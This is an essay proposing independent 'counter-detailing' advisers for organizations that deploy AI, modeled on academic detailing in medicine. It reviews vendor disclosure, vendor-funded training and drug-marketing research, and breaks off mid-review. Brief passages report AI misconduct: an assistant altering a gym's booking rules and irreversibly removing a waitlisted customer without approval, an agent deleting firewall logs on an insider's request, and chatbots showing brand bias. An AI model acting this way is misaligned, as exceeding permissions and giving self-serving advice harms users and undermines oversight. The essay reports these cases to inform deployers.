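# Independent counter-detailing as a way to get safety information to organizations that deploy AI

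## What is counter-detailing, and why propose it for AI?

Counter-detailing is the practice of sending trained, noncommercial visitors to explain the evidence to professionals whom sales representatives also visit. It developed in medicine. Drug companies have sent representatives to doctors' offices for more than a century, and universities, governments and insurers have sent their own visitors since the early 1980s. Organizations that adopt artificial intelligence are in some ways in the position doctors were in before then. They make decisions about complicated products, and the person who explains a product to them often works for the company that sells it.

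Business Matters' *What SMEs Should Ask a Software Partner About AI in 2026* (2026), an advice piece for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), begins with the example of a finance director reading the renewal pack from her company's payroll software supplier. She finds a new line announcing AI-assisted features. The pack doesn't include a definition of the features or any information about where the model runs or what data it receives. She forwards it to IT and asks whether they need to worry.

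A small firm's IT department will probably call the supplier. An account manager will arrange a demonstration, answer questions and leave a brochure, and that may be the only conversation the firm has with an outsider about the product. The account manager may be honest, and will know the software better than the customer does. But their job is to renew the contract, preferably with the new features switched on, so they have little reason to mention the payslips that the system got wrong for another customer, or to suggest leaving the features off for a year.

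*AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026) found that over half of the nearly 700 UK firms surveyed were using AI in early 2026, up from around a third in 2025. About one in ten had a system tailored to its own operations. Most relied on widely available tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and these firms may get no visit from a seller or anyone else.

*Why tech vendors are key to solving AI's adoption problem*, a TechRadar opinion piece, advises companies to rely on vendors for a clear picture of technical change, because vendors know the product and understand their customers' difficulties. Vendors do know their products best, but so do drug companies, and doctors still turned out to need another source of information about drugs.

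Written guidance from public bodies fills part of the gap. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), an analysis of the advice US states give their schools, found ready-made rubrics for judging vendors in the documents from Montana, Michigan and North Carolina, but no practical advice on judging vendors in many others. Only 33% of the documents addressed IT staff directly, though IT staff will probably evaluate the vendors.

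### The terms

The term comes from the drug industry, where detailing means visits by a company's sales representatives to professionals, to inform them about a product and persuade them to use it. Harvard Health's *Attention to detailing* (2006) traces the nickname "detailers" to the details about medicines that the representatives supply, supposedly in place of a plain sales pitch. By the 1980s detailing was a large operation. *Principles of Educational Outreach ('Academic Detailing') to Improve Clinical Decision Making* (Soumerai and Avorn, 1990) puts the number of representatives in the United States at about 28,000, or one for every ten office-based doctors. Detailing accounted for more than half of the estimated $3 billion a year that drug companies spent on promotion. A visit usually lasted less than ten minutes.

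Academic detailing keeps the visit but changes its purpose. A trained person with no commercial stake, usually a pharmacist, nurse or doctor, visits a prescriber, talks through a summary of the evidence and recommends specific changes. This visitor is called an academic detailer but need not be an academic. "Academic" refers to the content, which according to *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* comes only from noncommercial sources and expert reviews of the medical literature. *Knowledge translation of research findings* reproduces a formal definition from a research group within Cochrane, the network that reviews medical evidence. The definition's two main elements are that the visitor meets professionals where they practice and intends to change what they do. This excludes a lecture in a hotel or a courtesy call without a recommendation.

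Counter-detailing is academic detailing seen as a counterweight to commercial promotion. The term has been used in law as well as in medicine. A Vermont statute established a "counter-detailing" program and charged drug manufacturers fees to pay for it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2009) described this as making innovative companies finance the state's promotion of their generic competitors.

Counter-detailing can include recommending a product, despite what the name suggests. Jerry Avorn, the Harvard physician who devised academic detailing, told a US Senate committee that it was not a "Just Say No To Drugs" program (*Statement of Jerry Avorn, M.D.*, 2008). He said the materials sometimes encourage doctors to use more of an expensive drug, if the clinical trials support it. An AI counter-detailer could do the same, and might well advise the payroll customer to use the new features after changing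 two settings.

A deployer is an organization that uses an AI system in its own work. The European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, legally defines a deployer as any person or body using an AI system "under its authority", except for personal, nonprofessional use. The payroll customer becomes a deployer as soon as its staff use the new features. A vendor is a company that sells or supplies an AI system to deployers, whether or not it built the underlying model. The AI Act instead uses the term "provider" for a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. "Vendor" is more useful here because it includes resellers. It also covers the many software companies that build features on someone else's model. These companies may know about that model's failures only second-hand, whereas a drug representative works for the firm that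 ran the trials.

European law already requires public authorities to help deployers. Article 4 of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026 and reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, requires deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. The Commission and the member states must support those efforts, especially in small firms. The article specifies only one form of help, a set of practical examples on an information platform, and does not require officials to visit deployers.

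Independence means having no funding, ownership or career tie that rewards the adviser for giving a particular answer. It is a matter of degree, and advisers have to show it. Avorn has complained about companies that manage drug spending for insurers and sell "so-called academic detailing" as part of the contract, while drawing much of their revenue from manufacturers who pay them to shift market share. Avorn also recalls a health policy expert who wanted to work out the cost of a national program that the drug industry would fund. Avorn's remedy is full disclosure of financial ties. Disclosure lets the listener discount the advice, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Manufacturers' money also funded the Vermont program, but the manufacturers had no choice about paying, and the visits could cost them sales.

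### Where the idea came from

In Harvard Magazine's *"Unsales" Pitches*, Avorn recalled noticing, as a medical resident in the 1970s, that doctors' prescribing did not match the science taught in medical schools. In *Sharing the History & Origins of AD*, Avorn (2017) put part of the blame on an imbalance in communication. Drug companies sent well-trained people to talk with each doctor in person about their products, while academics, who may have understood the evidence better and more impartially, gave one-way lectures that often did little to change practice. When a US federal agency asked in 1979 for proposals to improve the quality and economy of prescribing, Avorn proposed using the industry's way of communicating to deliver noncommercial evidence. He and his colleagues trained pharmacists as "un-sales reps", an approach he named academic detailing, and the *New England Journal of Medicine*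 published a trial of it in 1983.

Soumerai and Avorn wanted to adopt the parts of detailing that help doctors make better decisions and leave out any technique that was manipulative or served only to sell. The two may be hard to separate cleanly, since an educator who sets out to change behavior is also trying to persuade. Part of their answer was that, in practice, the academic visitor acknowledges both sides of a controversy, cites the studies, and earns nothing extra when the doctor agrees.

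Avorn has also traced the idea to agricultural extension. Early in the twentieth century, the US Congress created the Agricultural Extension Service, which paid workers to travel from farm to farm with news of research on crops, fertilizers and irrigation. In *Details for doctors*, Avorn (2011) recalled wondering as a medical student whether the same model might suit health care. In this account, farmers missed out on research because it was no one's job to bring it to them, not because anyone was misleading them. Doctors also had no one assigned to bring them research, but in their case sales representatives had filled that gap.

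The distinction matters for AI because some deployers hear from a seller and others don't. The payroll customer does, and could use an independent view to balance the seller's. The shop that signed up for a chatbot online hears from nobody, so its situation is closer to the farmer's. An independent visit might help either, but only the payroll customer needs counter-detailing in the strict sense.

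In his Senate testimony, Avorn also noted that makers of generic drugs earn fractions of a penny on each pill, so they have neither the funds nor the incentive to visit doctors, even when the evidence favors their product. Competition between sellers therefore does not give doctors a balanced picture, because some good advice is not profitable enough for any seller to promote. Advice on AI seems to have the same problem. Rival vendors will gladly point out flaws in each other's systems, but none of them makes money from telling a customer to give its current system less access to the company's files, or to do without an AI system.

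### Three claims, two of them well studied

The proposal to bring counter-detailing to AI joins three separate claims, which are easier to keep apart with names:

- Influence: what sellers tell professionals shifts the professionals' decisions, and sometimes shifts them away from the evidence.
- Correction: visits from people with no commercial stake can shift those decisions back.
- Transfer: sellers' messages and independent visits affect organizations that deploy AI in much the way they affect doctors.

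Each claim can fail on its own. If influence were false, there would be nothing to counter, though the farmer's case for outreach would still hold. If correction were false, the problem would be real but visits would be the wrong remedy, and attention would move to regulation, contracts or better default settings. If transfer is false, the evidence from medicine may be excellent but irrelevant to the finance director. Transfer is an obvious worry because a doctor usually decides alone and records the decision in a prescription, which a researcher can count, while a firm's decision about AI may involve several people and leave no comparable record.

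For decades, researchers have studied how companies influence prescribing and how to correct that influence. *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions* reviews, study by study, the research on company promotion, which is still growing. Alosa Health, Avorn's own organization, notes that a Cochrane review had identified 69 randomized trials of corrective efforts by 2007. A randomized trial uses chance to decide which people, clinics or firms receive an intervention, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the intervention rather than from earlier differences. Many of the results are in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. For example, a rise from 40% to 44% in the share of firms that limit an AI system's access to their files is a rise of four points.

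Nobody appears to have run a trial of whether counter-detailing transfers to AI. The closest trials test whether support makes small firms adopt more AI. Aristidou et al. (2025), in *AI Adoption*, registered a UK trial of interventions to increase adoption, with workshops for randomly selected firms. Its main outcomes include the number of AI tools a firm has adopted, the share of employees who use them, and business performance. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes a similar randomized trial. Valero, Riom and Oliveira Cunha, in *Lessons from the implementation and evaluation*, report on a London program for shops, restaurants and similar businesses. It compared light-touch events, caseworker support with a voucher, and written information alone, but recruited too few firms for a robust statistical evaluation.

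These trials offer evidence on whether outsiders can reach small firms and change how they use technology. They count the tools a firm adopts and were not designed to measure safety, so a firm could raise its count by doing something unsafe, such as connecting an AI system to its bank account with no checks.

### What "safety information" means for a deployer

In medicine, the content of a visit is fairly well defined: which drug, for which patient, at what dose, with what risks. For AI, the closest thing to a legal template is the European Commission's *Article 13*, which lists what providers of high-risk systems must tell deployers. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, the accuracy a deployer can expect, foreseeable circumstances that could lead to harm, measures for human oversight, and how to collect and interpret the system's logs. The duty applies only to systems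 that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and the provider writes the instructions, but most of the list would be useful to any deployer.

Known failures come first, meaning how a system goes wrong, how often, and under what conditions. In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The user had approved neither change. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity and intelligence agency, connected the incident to specification gaming, a known pattern in which a system achieves the literal objective in a way its user never intended. A deployer who knows the pattern can look for it.

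Deployers also need to know which uses of AI are unsuitable. On May 1, 2026, six agencies from five countries released joint guidance on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with access to files, software or accounts (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organizations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest that an organization considering automating a repetitive process ask whether it could reduce or eliminate the process instead. A vendor's salesperson seems unlikely to give that advice.

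Settings and checks that reduce harm are the most practical part. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organization gives an agent that installs software updates broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, destroying records that would help investigators. The organization should give the agent access only to what updating requires, and should check who is asking. A smaller example is a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person using it.

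The last topic is what to do after an incident. New Business, reprinting advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, tells organizations to make sure their response plans cover an agent's failure, its misuse and loss of control over it. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Most incidents at a small deployer will be much less severe, but a firm whose payroll system has underpaid forty people still needs to know how to switch the feature off, which logs to keep, and whom to tell.

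Much of this advice is public and free. To use it, the finance director would have to know it existed, find it, and work out which few lines applied to payroll software.

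## Who tells organizations about the risks of the AI they adopt?

The case for AI counter-detailing assumes that organizations get most of their information about AI from vendors. In medicine, counts of drug representatives supported the equivalent assumption. A comparable figure for AI would require surveying deployers about whom they consulted before adopting a system, what those people told them about its risks, and whether they believed it. Surveys of AI adoption tend to cover which tools a firm uses and how often, so the share of information that comes from vendors is uncertain and the evidence that they dominate is indirect. There is fairly strong evidence that vendors disclose little and pay for some large free training programs, but weaker evidence about what a small firm hears in a typical month.

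### What vendors disclose when a buyer asks

In 2023 a group of US state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition to share tools for managing AI. More than 600 public organizations now belong. Its AI FactSheet is a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors about a system's purpose, training data, performance and weaknesses. In practice, vendors have to complete the form before they can join the coalition or sell to member agencies, and the coalition keeps a public registry of completed forms. An agency with the FactSheet is better placed than the finance director with her renewal pack, because hundreds of other buyers want the same answers.

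*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the 39 forms that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two of the researchers scored the forms on a three-point scale, using a transparency rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

Vendors did best at explaining what their tools were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score on that part of the rubric. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, meaning they gave little or no relevant information. One vendor wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images", without saying what the images showed. Twenty-one gave no performance results. Most of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number.

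The vendors that did give numbers often left out what a buyer would need to interpret them. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A city can't tell from this what questions the vendor asked, or whether the wrong answers were about library opening hours or about eviction. No vendor reported results on a publicly available dataset, so agencies also couldn't compare two products on the same test.

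The forms give a deployer some idea of unsuitable uses, since a clear statement of purpose at least suggests where a tool doesn't belong, but they help little with known failures.

This is partly because many vendors treated the form as marketing. One told the researchers that it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product, and another wanted to show what set it apart from the competition. The public registry encourages this, because it works as a searchable marketplace where agencies may first find a product. When asked how they had evaluated performance, several vendors cited business benefits, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". A buyer would also want to know how many of the faster reports contained errors. Some buyers also had little interest in technical detail. A finance specialist in a small city said that what mattered was how the product solved the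 problem.

The scores measure how much vendors wrote, not whether it was true, and the coalition's own review mostly checks that a form is complete. The vendors had all opted into a disclosure scheme, so vendors outside it may well disclose less. However, vendors may tell customers more in private than they write on a public form.

### Why vendors hold back

Vendors have reasons besides sales to withhold information. They worried, especially if they were small and had no legal department, that competitors could use public-records laws to request documents that a city holds. One complained to Kuehnert and colleagues that "everything's FOIAed", referring to the US Freedom of Information Act. Vendors regarded their prompts and methods as the core of the business, and one called them "our edge".

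Other vendors couldn't answer because they didn't know. Those that build on a larger company's model often have no access to its training data or internal workings. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development, and how their models did on internal tests, but much of this remains undisclosed. The reasons can be legitimate, such as protecting intellectual property or security, but secrecy can also hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed material. The report also describes information sharing between developers and deployers as fragmented.

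An account manager who can't answer a question about the model may honestly not know. An independent counter-detailer has no stake in the sale and so no reason to shade the answer, but has no more access to the developer's internal test results than the account manager does. Academic detailers in medicine can draw on published trials, but an AI counter-detailer would often have to work from general patterns of failure, incident reports and the customer's own records.

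A deployer that knows about a risk may still be unable to act on it. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, studied the early warning systems that colleges use to flag students who may drop out. When a vendor controls such a system, the college usually can't see or change how the model scores students, and can adjust only the resulting scores. The researchers simulated this situation with 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario, and tried six published methods for making the scores fairer across groups.

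The methods mostly moved errors from one group of students to another, without consistently reducing them. Two of them favored groups that were already doing well, because the versions tested used a group's size to decide who was disadvantaged. A college could end up with a dashboard that looks fairer while its advisers still miss the same struggling students. These results come from one college and a simulation, so the pattern may differ elsewhere, but they suggest that independent advice is most useful before a contract is signed, while the buyer can still ask for access to the model's workings.

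A city privacy specialist also told Kuehnert and colleagues about a vendor that felt safe enough in the relationship to give an imperfect but honest answer, which the two sides then worked on together. The researchers concluded that the FactSheet is more useful for opening a conversation than for judging a product, and recommended that the coalition not base any quality certificate on it alone. They suggested adding independent audits, trial runs, and ways for governments to tell each other about products they have bought.

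### False claims

Vendors can usually leave information out of a brochure lawfully, but a false claim about a product may break the law, and regulators have pursued some AI vendors over such claims. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning that its software almost never invented something dangerous. The attorney general's office concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate. The company disputed this, but agreed to explain how it calculates any such figure it advertises.

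Two months later the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-based weapons scanners to schools and other customers. The commission alleged that Evolv had overstated how reliably its scanners could tell weapons from harmless items such as laptops. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.

The customers in both cases were institutions with professional staff, and both had bought the product before any regulator examined the claims. Cases like these also require a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. An investigator can check an error rate of one in 100,000 much more easily than one FactSheet vendor's assurance that its "thoughtful design" lets customers use AI safely and ethically. If regulators punish only precise claims, a cautious vendor may make vaguer ones, which would leave deployers with even less information.

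### Who pays for the free training

Small firms may be able to talk to someone about AI at a Small Business Development Center (SBDC). These centers form a national network that trains and advises American business owners, and their advisers sell no software. In September 2024 Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, gave the network $10 million. Gevelber (2024) announced in *New initiatives to help small businesses grow with AI* that the money would pay for a training program called AI U and for "AI clinics" where college students advise local firms. The clinics' advisers would receive scholarships to take a Google course. AI U would include a Google workshop meant to help small businesses "take advantage of Google's AI-powered tools".

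Georgia CEO's *UGA SBDC to Operationalize Portion of $10M Google Grant* (2024) reports that a University of Georgia adviser joined the nine-member committee that developed the curriculum, "Grow Your Business with AI-Powered Tools by Google". The committee trained 180 center staff from around the country at a single conference, the start of an effort expected to reach 100,000 businesses. Staff "versed in Google AI technology" would lead Georgia's free clinics.

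The network expanded the offer in March 2026, announcing five updated AI U modules for its advisers and inviting business owners to take Google's AI Professional Certificate for free. According to America's SBDC's *Why AI Training is the New Competitive Standard for Small Business* (2026), anyone who enrolls also gets three free months of Google Workspace, the company's office software, and its Google AI Pro subscription. The commercial logic is similar to that of the free samples drug representatives leave with doctors. After three months, the firm will have its documents in Google's products and be used to working in them, and it will have to start paying or move.

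The training does include some safety content. Center staff, not Google, developed the 2026 modules, which cover data privacy and have a new unit on AI agents. Georgia's resources include an AI risk assessment. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that any adviser has pushed a client toward Google against the client's interest, and a free course is probably better for most owners than no course. But advisers who learned the subject from a curriculum named after Google's tools will know those tools best, and the program's funding doesn't reward them for advising a client to wait a year before adopting AI.

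Schools have a larger program of the same kind. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the second-largest US teachers' union, launched the National Academy for AI Instruction with its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers. Gecker (2025), in *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training*, reported that Microsoft was giving the academy $12.5 million over five years, OpenAI $8 million plus $2 million in technical resources, and Anthropic $500,000. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers, about one in ten in the country.

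The money comes with products. OpenAI's *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025) lists priority access to the company's technology and credits for building classroom tools on it. OpenAI's engineers also help fit AI tools into schools' own learning systems.

Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, defended the agreement by saying, "There is no one else who is helping us with this," and said that the union had approached the companies, not the other way around. Under the agreement, educators design and lead the sessions, the union owns the materials, and trainers may use any company's tools. The National Education Association, the largest teachers' union, set similar terms for a $325,000 grant from Microsoft. Robin Lake, who directs the Center on Reinventing Public Education, cautioned that the initiatives are private and that the companies running them "have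 a stake", a concern that applies to both unions.

At a three-hour AFT workshop in San Antonio that Gecker attended, about 50 teachers tried ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and two tools made for schools. Google had given the academy nothing, so the rule about any company's tools seems to be genuine. A trainer opened by acknowledging that many teachers don't want to use AI, then told them that AI, "like it or not, is part of our world". The union's terms do more to protect teachers from a bias toward one company's product than from a bias toward using AI at all, which all three funders have an interest in.

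### What the union did next

The strongest evidence that the money did not buy the union's silence is that its leaders later took positions that would lose the funders customers. In a speech in May 2026, Weingarten called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools and on companion chatbots for anyone under 16. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the New York affiliate, has said that AI is not yet appropriate for students below high school.

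The union then negotiated with the funders, and on September 9, 2026 it announced an agreement with Microsoft on privacy and safety in schools. *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the agreement contains ten enforceable protections. Microsoft must report data breaches within 72 hours, certify its compliance every year and have humans review AI decisions. A school district that writes the standard into its contract can cancel it and seek damages if Microsoft breaks the rules. *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (ABC News, 2026) adds that outside auditors will check compliance and that Microsoft must explain to families in plain language how its tools work.

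Anthropic signed an agreement with the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) in November that covers Claude for Teachers (Sparks, 2026). AFT (2026) described the agreement as legally binding and enforceable in thousands of schools. According to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026), schools, teachers and parents must receive easily understood documents that explain the product's limitations, the data it collects and the safeguards that are switched on.

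This is much closer to safety information than most of what vendors wrote on the FactSheet, because Microsoft and Anthropic have accepted duties that a contract can enforce. Vendors answer the FactSheet's open questions voluntarily and risk little by being vague. A very large union negotiated for the contractual duties, and an individual district could hardly have won the same terms.

A district may still need someone to tell it that the terms exist. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) requires each company that signs it to offer the protections to any district that asks, through a process that is easy to find. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, went further and said that from November 1 the protections would cover every district Microsoft works with, even if the district did nothing. Where a company waits for districts to ask, well-informed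 districts will benefit first.

Josh Golin, who directs the children's online safety nonprofit Fairplay, called the Microsoft provisions meaningful but worried that schools may take a strong privacy agreement as a sign that they should use the tool, even though the agreement does not address whether AI belongs in classrooms, or at what age. Golin also noted that Google, the dominant supplier of technology to American schools, had not said whether it would offer similar terms, and that schools use thousands of AI products from smaller companies. Weingarten hopes the safeguards will one day be "embedded in law", according to *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026).

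The academy's parent organization has been more independent than its funding would suggest, and has won concessions that leaflets could not have won. But teachers will mostly encounter the academy through its workshops, which exist to help them use AI.

### Advice from the AI itself

A deployer can also ask a chatbot whether it is safe to use. This is quick and free, and the answer may be good, but it comes from the vendor's own product. *DarkBench* (Kran et al., 2025) tested chatbots from five leading companies for manipulative behavior and found that some favored their developers' products, which it calls brand bias. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse. Still, an organization would be unwise to rely on a product's own assistant when deciding whether to get a second opinion on that product.

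Advertising is another route for commercial influence. OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' medical questions, has been free to clinicians because advertisers, including drug companies, pay for it. Even if an advertisement doesn't change the answer it appears next to, it puts a drug company's message in front of a doctor who is making a decision. Drug representatives try to do the same, but they need the doctor to agree to a visit.

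### What independent sources offer

When judging an alternative to vendors, it helps to ask whether the source is independent, whether it contacts deployers or leaves them to find it, whether its advice fits the deployer's own case, and whether anyone has checked that the advice changes what deployers do.

Official guidance, such as the six agencies' advice on AI agents, is the most independent source. Professional bodies can give advice closer to the reader's own work. In 2024, for example, the American Bar Association advised US lawyers on how their duties of competence and confidentiality apply when they use generative AI. A lawyer can act on that more easily than on general advice about risk. But readers have to look for both kinds of guidance themselves, and the people who write it can't know which product a reader has bought or how it was configured.

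The *International AI Safety Report* is aimed even less at deployers. It is written for policymakers and makes no specific policy recommendations. Its writing team had full control over the text, and more than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. The report contains little that a payroll manager could act on, but much that would help someone preparing to advise payroll managers.

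Bengio and colleagues find that evaluators who test a model before its release can't foresee every use, and that good test scores don't guarantee good behavior in practice, so advisers should be cautious about outside testing. They cite a study in which language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as offering unsafe medical advice, but scored about the same as other models on standard tests. A small firm that chose its chatbot from a published ranking would not see this difference.

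Buyers also rely on certificates. The agencies that Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed often fall back on SOC 2 reports or ISO standards, which cover a company's general practices. These are useful, but they don't show whether a model's answers are accurate or biased. The researchers noted that no comparable certificates existed for accuracy or bias.

Other buyers may be the most promising source. A city that has used a permit-review tool for a year knows things about it that won't appear in the vendor's brochure or a laboratory test. The GovAI Coalition already brings such cities together, and its FactSheet gives them a common set of questions. More than 50 vendors take part in the coalition's activities, so it isn't wholly separate from them. Kuehnert and colleagues suggested that the coalition support the exchange of buyers' experiences, but the value of doing so hasn't yet been shown.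 The coalition is also for governments, and a shop that signed up for a chatbot online has no similar group to rely on unless a trade association provides one.

| Source | Independent of AI vendors? | Comes to the deployer? | Fits the deployer's case? | What has been studied or counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor documents such as the FactSheet | No | When a buyer asks | Partly; good on purpose, thin on failures | Kuehnert and colleagues scored the content |
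| AI advice at SBDCs | Partly; public advisers, Google money and courses | Yes | Yes, in individual consultations | Expected number of businesses reached |
| Teachers' union academy | Partly; union control, vendor money | Yes | Partly; fits teachers, not each school's systems | Target number of teachers trained |
| Official and professional guidance | Yes | No | Sometimes fits a profession, rarely a product | Content of US state guidance for schools |
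| GovAI Coalition's peer network | Mostly; vendors take part | Yes, for members | Yes, for local government | The form, not the exchange between buyers |

The programs that send a person to talk to deployers take vendors' money, while the sources with no vendor money mostly publish documents. Avorn noticed much the same division in medicine. The AI cases here are few, and other countries or industries may have better ones.

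### Proposals for public advisers

Two American proposals would have public advisers inform organizations about these risks. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has argued for an "AI Extension", named after and modeled on agricultural extension. It would suit firms that no seller visits, such as the shop with the online chatbot. It is still a proposal, so the case for it rests on the record of extension in farming.

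The AI for Main Street Act has gone further, passing the House of Representatives by 395 votes to 14 in January 2026 (The Lobby, *AI for Main Street Act*). The text that the House passed would require SBDCs to help small firms evaluate AI, give them guidance and training on its use, and conduct outreach "to the extent practical" (U.S. Congress, *AI for Main Street Act*).

The wording leans toward adoption. The centers would teach firms to use AI to protect their data, improve their cybersecurity and plan for the unexpected. These uses are worthwhile, but teaching a firm to use AI for cybersecurity is different from teaching it about the security problems an AI agent brings. A center could choose to cover those problems under its duty to teach "best practices" and help firms evaluate AI.

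The bill also authorizes no additional money, and it has no rule about who may fund the advice or write the course. A center that must cover AI without a larger budget will look for free teaching material, and Google already supplies some. The bill could therefore enlarge the audience for vendor-funded training, even if no one in Congress intends it. Congress could easily add a requirement to disclose vendor funding or to include some material that no vendor paid for.

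There is still time to add one. The Senate referred the bill to its small business committee, and the tracking service BillTrack50 still listed it as not passed in mid-June 2026. At the end of September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs. Bloomberg Government's *AI Training for Small Business Offered in Bipartisan Senate Bill* (2026) describes a separate Senate bill from February, which would have the Commerce Department develop AI toolkits with the Small Business Administration and distribute them to small firms. These toolkits could be free of vendors' influence, but small-firm owners would still have to read them without help.

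## How far do drug representatives change what doctors prescribe?

Nobody appears to have measured how a vendor's free training affects a firm's choices about AI. In medicine, researchers have spent more than forty years measuring how sellers affect doctors' choices, often using pharmacies' prescription records. Drug companies buy the same records to decide which doctors to visit, which makes the research harder to interpret.

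### How a representative works

*Following the Script* (Fugh-Berman and Ahari, 2007) describes how drug representatives work. Adriane Fugh-Berman is a physician who studies drug marketing, and Shahram Ahari is a former representative. Ahari had testified in the lawsuit over New Hampshire's ban on selling doctors' prescribing data, where he called it a fiction that representatives provide a necessary service. Both oppose detailing, so their article is better evidence of what representatives do than of how well detailing works. But much of the article draws on industry trade magazines and a Merck training guide, which are harder to dismiss.

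Companies hire presentable, outgoing people and train them to assess each doctor. A representative looks around the office for something to talk about, such as a tennis racquet, a Russian novel or a family photograph, and usually types what the doctor says into a database afterward, including the children's names and birthdays. Representatives ask friendly doctors to prescribe their drugs as a favor and give skeptical ones reprints from medical journals. If a doctor refuses visits, the representative takes the staff to lunch and hopes they will pass the message on.

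Most of the gifts are small, such as pens and mugs that keep the drug's name on the doctor's desk, though heavy prescribers may get silk ties or golf bags. Free samples are more useful to everyone. They help representatives get in to see doctors, and patients who start on a sample are almost always prescribed the same drug afterward. Representatives hand out samples only of the most promoted drugs, which are usually the most expensive. Some doctors use samples to treat poor patients for free, but the companies dislike this because it "cannibalizes" sales.

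Representatives can influence prescribing without saying anything false. In *GPs' perceptions of their relationship with the pharmaceutical industry*, an interview study, one general practitioner said of representatives that "obviously they're telling you about all the good trials". Another gave the example of a company that brings in a specialist to talk about the importance of vitamin D. The specialist never recommends a brand, but the sponsor sells a vitamin D supplement.

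Representatives don't need to know much medicine to influence doctors. Kathleen Slattery-Moschkau, another former representative, said in *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?* that she and most of her colleagues had no science background, but doctors would bring patients' charts to her and ask for advice.

Pharmacies sell their prescription records, without patients' names, to data companies. The largest of these, IMS Health, had records of about 70% of the prescriptions filled in US community pharmacies. If a record identifies the doctor only by number, the data company looks up the name in a file licensed from the American Medical Association, which earned more than $44 million from its database products in 2005. Drug companies rank doctors from one to ten by how much they prescribe. A representative can see which drugs a doctor favors and whether the last few visits changed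 what the doctor prescribes.

Fugh-Berman and Ahari report that the number of US representatives grew from 38,000 in 1995 to 100,000 in 2005, or about one for every 2.5 doctors whom companies targeted. Doctors who prescribe little may never see a representative. If detailing were an educational service, they argue, companies would provide it to every doctor. That argument isn't quite decisive, because anyone with a limited budget for teaching doctors might also start with those who treat the most patients. But the companies also classify doctors by loyalty and attitude, which would matter much less to a teacher.

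### What doctors say influences them

In 1982, Avorn, Chen and Hartley tested whether drug marketing influences doctors more than most of them would probably like to think. They asked primary care doctors how much advertisements and salespeople influenced them, and what they believed about propoxyphene, a painkiller, and cerebral "vasodilators", drugs meant to widen blood vessels in the brain. The commercial message about both differed from the scientific evidence, so a doctor's opinion of the drugs was a clue to whether it came from marketing or research.

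The 1984 review *Efficacy and Cost containment in Hospital and Pharmacotherapy* describes a study in which even doctors who said that salespeople had little influence on them held beliefs that matched the commercial message. The study can't show whether they got these beliefs from a representative, an advertisement or a colleague who had met a representative. It also covers two drug groups on which the sellers and the scientists disagreed, so it doesn't show how often marketing misleads doctors. But the finding is a good reason not to measure influence by asking people whether they feel influenced, and a survey of AI deployers would have the same weakness.

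Many doctors recognize that representatives are biased, but this may not be enough to protect them. In a survey of 2,608 practicing physicians that Fugh-Berman and Ahari cite, about three-quarters found representatives' information very or somewhat useful, but only 9% called it very accurate. *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions* reviews more recent work in which 73% of 310 doctors in Jordan agreed that promotion influences their practice. It also describes an experiment with 1,311 US oncologists in which promotional material still influenced how they saw early data, even with the disclosures that regulators require.

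### What the reviews found

By 2000 there were enough studies for a systematic review, which searches for all the research on a question and assesses it by fixed rules. Wazana's review identified eight studies that linked promotion to more prescribing, higher costs and "nonrational prescribing". *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost* (Spurling, Mansfield and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 58 studies, most of them American.

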